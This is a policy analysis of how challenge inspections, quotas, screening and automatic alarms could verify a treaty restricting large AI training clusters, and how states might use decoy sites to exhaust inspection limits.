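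| Evidence | Demonstrated | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Recognising data centres above 10 megawatts in one test; checking construction claims; estimating power | Searching whole countries for sites that a government is hiding |
| Heat | Showing activity at a known bitcoin mine | Using heat to rank suspicious sites under a treaty |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads are measurable | Sharing utilities' records with foreign inspectors |
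| Chip records | Tracing 78 percent of leading chips to owners | Checks of sales records by international inspectors |
| Devices on or near chips | Some security features already common in chips | Reliable reports from chips that a hostile government controls |

### The price of waiting

Satellite monitoring takes time, but it doesn't warn the violator as a question would. A government should therefore finish its silent checks before it asks any questions.

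Whether to ask questions before visiting depends on how likely the evidence is to survive the delay. In the example with 100 sites, 20 immediate visits have a 36 percent chance of finding a violation. If questions worked as well as the first screen, they would raise that chance to 96 percent provided the evidence survived, but they would also give the violator time to clear both real sites. Asking is then better if the evidence has more than a 38 percent chance of surviving. If the decoys have good cover stories and 80 sites remain after the questions, that threshold rises to 90 percent. Good decoys therefore make the early steps of a staged system less informative and the delay harder to justify.

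Some kinds of evidence last much longer than others. A substation or a reactor hall will still be there in 15 days. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that an underground test can release, has a half-life of about five days, so about a seventh would be left after 15 days. A computer's owner can delete files in minutes and move the chips by truck. The violation itself may also end quickly. With 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about three days. A government that received a question on the first day of the run could finish it, wait another week and still answer within the CWC's deadline.

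With a fixed deadline, the inspecting state knows the longest it will have to wait. Ten days is reasonable for a chemical plant, whose operators may need to collect records from several offices, but negotiators can agree on less, as they did with the 48 hours in the test ban treaty. However, a host with something to hide will use all the time it is allowed. A very short deadline also makes it harder for an honest host to give a convincing answer, so inspectors visit more innocent sites.

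**Freezing the site** protects evidence while questions are being answered. Under New START, the host had to stop missiles from leaving a base within an hour of the inspectors naming it. Under the CWC, the host need not start recording departing vehicles until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which is at least a day after it learns the location. If another state asked about the site ten days earlier, the host has had 11 days to remove things unrecorded. A new treaty could require the log to start when the question arrives. At an undeclared site, there would be no inspectors or cameras at the gate yet, so the freeze would at first depend on satellites and the host's own records.

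For a data centre, the treaty would have to say what the freeze covers. A ban on removing equipment costs an honest operator very little, but it lets a forbidden training run continue. Switching the computers off stops the run but is expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt, so a 100-megawatt site has about $2.6 billion worth. If the equipment lasts five years, a shutdown wastes about $14 million over ten days, or $3 million over two, before counting lost customers. The owner of an empty hall would lose nothing, so a full shutdown would penalise honest hosts more than decoy builders, and a hostile government could ask questions just to switch off its rival's computers. A short ban on moving equipment, with a duty to preserve records, is easier to defend, although outsiders could not be sure that the host had kept every file.

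Requesting a visit without asking a question first saves the most time, and the CWC already allows it. But if states always did this, they could screen sites only with their own satellites, and they would use up visits on decoys that a question might have exposed. A treaty could limit how often states skip the question. Suppose the state with 20 visits may use four of them without asking first, for cases such as trucks lining up at a suspicious building. A violator could stage emergencies to waste those four, but the other 16 visits would still go to the screened list of about 21 sites. The chance of finding a real one would fall from 96 percent to about 90.

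## Which rules would suit an AI agreement?

Screening shortens the list of suspicious sites, but a treaty must still specify how many of the remaining sites inspectors may enter and who can send them. No AI agreement with on-site inspections is in force, so every such rule for AI is still a proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten found challenge inspections in six of the eight detailed proposals they compared. At least two drafts also set a yearly limit, which is 20 in both.

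### Two drafts with the same limit

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI much smarter than humans would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The book's draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would ban such AI. Governments would have to move every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where a new international agency would monitor it. Challenge inspections would cover any clusters that governments left undeclared.

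Any party could ask the agency for a challenge inspection, and the agency's own analysts could also bring a case to its Executive Council. The council could request more information, drop the matter or approve the inspection by a majority. The host would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, during which officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is much stricter than the CWC, which lets a host wait up to 108 hours and exempts people and private cars from the search. But both the host and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the team's members. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should stop a host from rejecting one inspector after another while it removes evidence.

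Article X of the draft, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, but a majority of the council can change the limit. The council's 15 members are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect, and none has a veto over inspections. A majority that wants a 21st inspection can therefore raise the limit, so a violator can't exhaust the quota with decoys while most of the council still wants to inspect. But the limit also gives the host very little protection, because a hostile majority could raise it to 200.

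Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the book's authors also work, wrote a later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It keeps the limit of 20 and most of the procedure but changes who decides.

| | Book's draft | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members | United States and China at first |
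| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Yearly limit per country | 20 | 20 |
| Changing the limit | Majority | Consensus |
| Deadline for access | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Article X of the 2025 agreement makes no exception for a council member that is itself the suspect, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory and would not need decoys. The limit matters more for other countries. Either power could keep it at 20 to protect a friendly country, so decoys could exhaust it.

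Running out of visits would also be more dangerous under an AI agreement than under the CWC. As a last resort, the 2025 agreement lets a state sabotage or bomb a facility if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. A government with no visits left would have to judge a convincing decoy from a distance, and it might bomb an empty hall. That risk should make some violators more reluctant to build decoys, but the government would discover its mistake only after the attack.

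The website describes the numbers in the book's draft as guesses. Neither draft ties its limit to a country's size, so China would have to accept as many visits as Luxembourg.

### Alarms that need no accuser

Both drafts depend on a council that is willing to act on a suspicion. One of the essays from a two-day event in April 2026 proposes a way to avoid this dependence. At the event, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students looked for lessons for AI in the treaty database of the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University.

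In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state making an accusation. This matters, they say, because states tend not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron.

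Syria, which had Russia's support, fits this explanation. The American accusations against Iran fit it less well, since outside experts also point to fears of retaliation and of exposing intelligence sources. An automatic alarm would help with those problems too, because no government would have to accuse another or reveal how it knows something, and none would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. If states become too fearful to request inspections before they run out of visits, the automatic alarm is probably the most useful idea in any of the proposals.

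It helps much less when an inspectorate has few visits available. Suppose a country has 200 large data centres, the network checks each one weekly, and an innocent site sets off the alarm in 1 percent of checks. That makes 104 false alarms a year, about five times the limit of 20 visits in the two drafts. To stay within that limit, the network could raise no more than one false alarm in every 520 checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to later work, although that is most of the difficulty.

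An automatic alarm may also be easier to fool than a government. A violator that learns what triggers the alarm can set it off at a legal site by switching computers on and off, while keeping its hidden site below the threshold. The hidden site sends no data to the network, so only electricity and export records could reveal it.

One remedy is to have each alarm trigger a visit with a fixed, public probability, as in von Stengel's frequency rule. If that probability is one in five, 104 alarms lead to about 21 visits. Staging alarms then only brings the host more visits, but a hidden site risks a visit only if it sets off an alarm itself.

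Two other essays from the event deal with who should inspect and how deeply. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that international bodies run only 21 percent of the 99 inspection arrangements in the database, but nine of the 13 that involve challenges. Thirteen is a small sample, and it includes treaty provisions whether or not anyone has used them. *Who Watches?* recommends starting with government oversight of AI labs under two-country agreements while preparing an international inspectorate.

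In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues gave the verification rules of 31 agreements scores out of 100, with extra weight for deep access and for inspections that a host cannot delay or reject. New START came second with 57, behind START I with 59. The scores measure only the written rules, so New START lost no points for the years in which Russia turned inspectors away. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggers to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data.

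### Inspectors who stay

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by contrast, favours deep access. The commentary proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. They would have no quota of visits, so decoys could not use it up.

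The American monitors at the Votkinsk missile factory are a precedent for resident inspectors. Thirty of them lived beside the factory for 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. But they monitored what left the factory, while inspectors under an AI agreement would read nearly everything inside a site.

A company could still waste resident inspectors' time, for instance by running harmless jobs that resemble forbidden training. This seems like a minor problem, because an inspector already on site can ask about a strange job the same day. AI Frontiers also suggests using AI agents to search the records.

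Companies will object that rivals would learn their trade secrets. According to the commentary, inspectors would change little because these secrets already leak through departing staff, hackers and spies. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector with full reading rights gets all of a company's secrets on the first day, while a spy may get some of them after years of effort. The difference would be large for a government that expects its secrets to give it a decisive lead.

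Resident inspectors also can't see a project in an undeclared building. AI Frontiers proposes finding such buildings with chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data. If this evidence pointed to a suspicious building, someone would still have to look inside, so the agreement would still need challenge inspections and its drafters would have to decide how many to allow.

### Testing the rules on 60 sites

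Suppose a country has 60 suspicious sites, one of which holds a forbidden cluster. It then adds 60 decoys, bringing the list to 120. Inspectors pick sites at random from the list, always recognise the cluster when they reach it, and learn nothing from one site about the others. The cluster stays in place all year, and the host never refuses a visit.

The screen in the table passes 90 percent of real sites and strong decoys, and 30 percent of innocent sites and weak decoys.

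| Rule | 60 sites | 120 sites, weak decoys | 120 sites, strong decoys | Visits with strong decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat limit of 20 | 33% | 17% | 17% | 20 |
| Half of the suspicious sites | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| Limit of 20, with ten visits returned | 50% | 25% | 25% | 30 |
| Screen, then flat limit of 20 | about 90% | 49% | 25% | 20 |
| Screen, then 20 visits or half of the remaining sites, whichever is more | about 90% | 49% | 45% | 36 |

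**The flat limit** loses half its value when the list doubles, for the reasons in Dresher's model. This result depends heavily on there being only one real site. If the violator had split its chips among 15 sites, all on the list of 120, 20 visits would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

**Half of the suspicious sites** is the only rule in the table that decoys don't weaken. But the CFE Treaty based its percentages on what the host declared, while this rule uses what the rival suspects, so a hostile government could list 100 more warehouses and get 50 more visits. The inspectorate also needs enough staff to use its rights. If it can manage only 40 visits, its chance of visiting any given site is 33 percent when there are 120.

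**Returned visits** raise the chance from 17 to 25 percent, but only if inspectors get all ten back in time to use them. If the treaty returns a visit only when inspectors prove staging, the first figure in the row drops to 33 percent, because that case has no decoys and so no staging to prove. With 120 sites, about half of the visits go to decoys. If inspectors can prove staging in one case out of five, they get back about two visits, and their chance is a little over 18 percent.

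**The screen** does best when there are no decoys. It leaves about 18 innocent sites and usually the real one, so 20 visits cover nearly all of them. The number of innocent sites that pass will vary, which lowers the 90 percent to about 87. With 60 weak decoys, the screen still does far better than the flat limit. Strong decoys cut its result to 25 percent, so the quality of the decoys matters more here than their number.

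**The last rule** protects against this by letting the quota grow with the number of sites left after screening. With 60 sites, half of those left is about nine, so the limit stays at 20 visits. With strong decoys, about 73 sites remain and the inspectors get 36 visits. An honest host would rarely face more than 20 unless its ordinary buildings looked unusually suspicious. The agency's analysts would have to run the screen, because an accuser could keep every site on the list to get extra visits. A host would probably also insist on a ceiling, perhaps 40 visits, and a violator with enough strong decoys could then still exhaust the quota.

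### Large sites are few, small ones are everywhere

A list of 60 suspicious sites is plausible only for large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though it probably misses some in China. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An AI inspectorate working at that pace could visit each of these data centres about twice a year. Inspecting a data centre may take longer than an average nuclear check, but one visit a year would be enough.

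A treaty could handle large sites mostly with routine inspections if it required states to register every building with the power supply and cooling for 10 megawatts of computing, whether or not it contains AI chips. If a violator registers a decoy of that size, inspectors can check it on a routine visit without using up a challenge inspection. If the violator doesn't register it, it has broken the duty to register, and nobody needs to prove why it built the decoy.

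Scher and Thiergart give two reasons for doubting such a rule. More than 80 percent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time at sites without AI chips. Some large data centres also run governments' classified networks, which few governments would open to foreigners. Scher and Thiergart would monitor the chips instead. But inspectors can't use chip records to rule out a particular building, so some register of large sites would still be useful against decoys, perhaps with special access rules for classified sites.

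Small clusters are a different problem because no realistic inspection quota would help inspectors find them. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and their air conditioners resemble units found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is about the size of such a container. At 3,000 visits a year, inspectors would need three to ten years to see each one once. Twenty random challenge inspections among 10,000 sites would have a one in 500 chance of finding the right one. A violator at that scale would not need decoys, and inspectors would have to rely on chip sales records and informants.

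The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before a deal. This range is an 80 percent confidence interval from the group's model of one particular agreement, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for later detection. The group says its members had different intuitions and that it remains very uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, inspectors would be looking for several big clusters or one enormous one, and either should be easier to find than the single site in the table.

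Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would therefore add little if decoys protected undeclared ones, and inspecting large buildings would add little if small clusters could do the same work.

### Work that ends within months

Training a leading model takes several months on thousands of chips. If inspectors spread 20 visits evenly over the year, only five fall within a three-month training run. Their chance of catching it in progress is 8 percent if there are 60 suspicious sites and 4 percent if there are 120.

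Both drafts reduce this problem by making an undeclared cluster a violation in itself. Inspectors who arrive after the training has finished can still find the chips, and may prevent the next training run. But they can't retrieve the finished model, which the violator may have copied elsewhere on the last day.

A yearly quota would work badly here, because if inspectors made their last visit early in the year, a violator could train a whole model before the next January. A quota of five visits per quarter would shorten the longest gap to less than three months. But it would also prevent a burst of inspections when governments are most alarmed, as Russia's neighbours were in March 2014. If a crisis began in January and there were 120 suspicious sites, inspectors could check only five of them, or 4 percent, before April.

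Releasing the visits one by one and letting unused ones accumulate would leave inspectors without an available visit for at most 18 days. That is too short to train a leading model, but 10,000 H100s could finish the smallest runs that the drafts forbid, which retrain an existing model, in about seven hours each. A compromise would be to make eight visits available in January and add one each month. Inspectors could then react quickly at the start of the year and would never wait more than a month for another visit, but the host would have to accept occasional clusters of visits.

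Neither draft gives the council a deadline for deciding on a challenge inspection. Under the 2025 agreement, the suspected state must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the CWC allows. The host's 24 hours start only when the council calls for an inspection. Three weeks of council debate would undo most of the benefit of these short deadlines. The CWC avoids this problem by giving its council 12 hours to vote to block an inspection.

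### Trade secrets

Inspectors can check some things at a data centre without learning what its owner is working on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal for auditors to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

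At an undeclared site, inspectors first need to find out whether there are AI chips, which they can do by opening the racks, without reading any data. If the hall is empty, they can leave almost at once, having learned no trade secrets. An agreement could therefore exempt a visit from the quota if the building turned out to contain no computers, without anyone having to argue over the host's intentions.

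The rule would defeat the cheapest decoys, because inspecting an empty hall would now use up only the inspectors' time. A violator could respond by putting a few old servers in each hall. A hostile government could also exploit the rule by naming aircraft hangars and weapons laboratories for inspection, since these contain no AI chips but many other secrets. Limiting these free visits to ten a year would contain the damage and give roughly the result in the table's third row.

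### Separate budgets, emergency visits and penalties

The book's draft already separates routine from challenge inspections. Its limit of 20 applies only to challenge inspections, and the agency monitors declared facilities under other articles. Decoys therefore can't use up the monitoring of declared chips, whereas under the CFE Treaty they could use up some of the inspections meant for declared sites.

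In principle this is clearly the better design, but both budgets would probably rely on the same inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready for use today but labour-intensive and hard to scale. Good inspectors would also be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's 2020 budget. To keep the budgets separate, the agency would need a reserve team that it didn't send on routine visits, and its members would be idle for much of the year.

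Emergency visits add little if inspectors use them like ordinary ones. In the example with 120 sites, five extra visits raise the chance of detection from 17 to 21 percent. But a single visit based on a whistleblower's tip that is right half the time does as much as 60 random visits to the same list. It makes sense to reserve emergency visits for evidence of this quality, and both drafts protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. However, a government can also send a false whistleblower. This takes more skill than building a decoy shed, but a good liar could use up a whole year's emergency visits. If the council has to check each source thoroughly first, emergency visits lose much of their speed.

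Inspectors should also keep a few random visits, because a false whistleblower can't influence which sites those visits go to. Baker lists random sampling among arms control's standard defences against deception.

Penalties for proven staging could be much heavier in an AI agreement than a fine based on inspection costs. If the council in the 2025 agreement finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make a state give up AI hardware. The book's draft puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so losing 10,000 H100s would cost a state about $310 million. That is roughly twice the €153 million charge that would have deterred a decoy in the earlier example, where staying hidden was worth €100 million. A loss of that size would not deter a government that valued its secret project in the billions.

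The council would first have to treat staging as a violation. Both drafts forbid deliberate concealment that hinders other states' satellites and sensors, but a fake data centre doesn't conceal anything in the ordinary sense. A treaty should therefore also forbid sites that imitate a violation. Proving a breach would be hard because the industry puts up halls before it has the chips to fill them. And if the council in the 2025 agreement decides on penalties by consensus, as it does on inspections, the United States and China would each have to agree to any penalty against itself.
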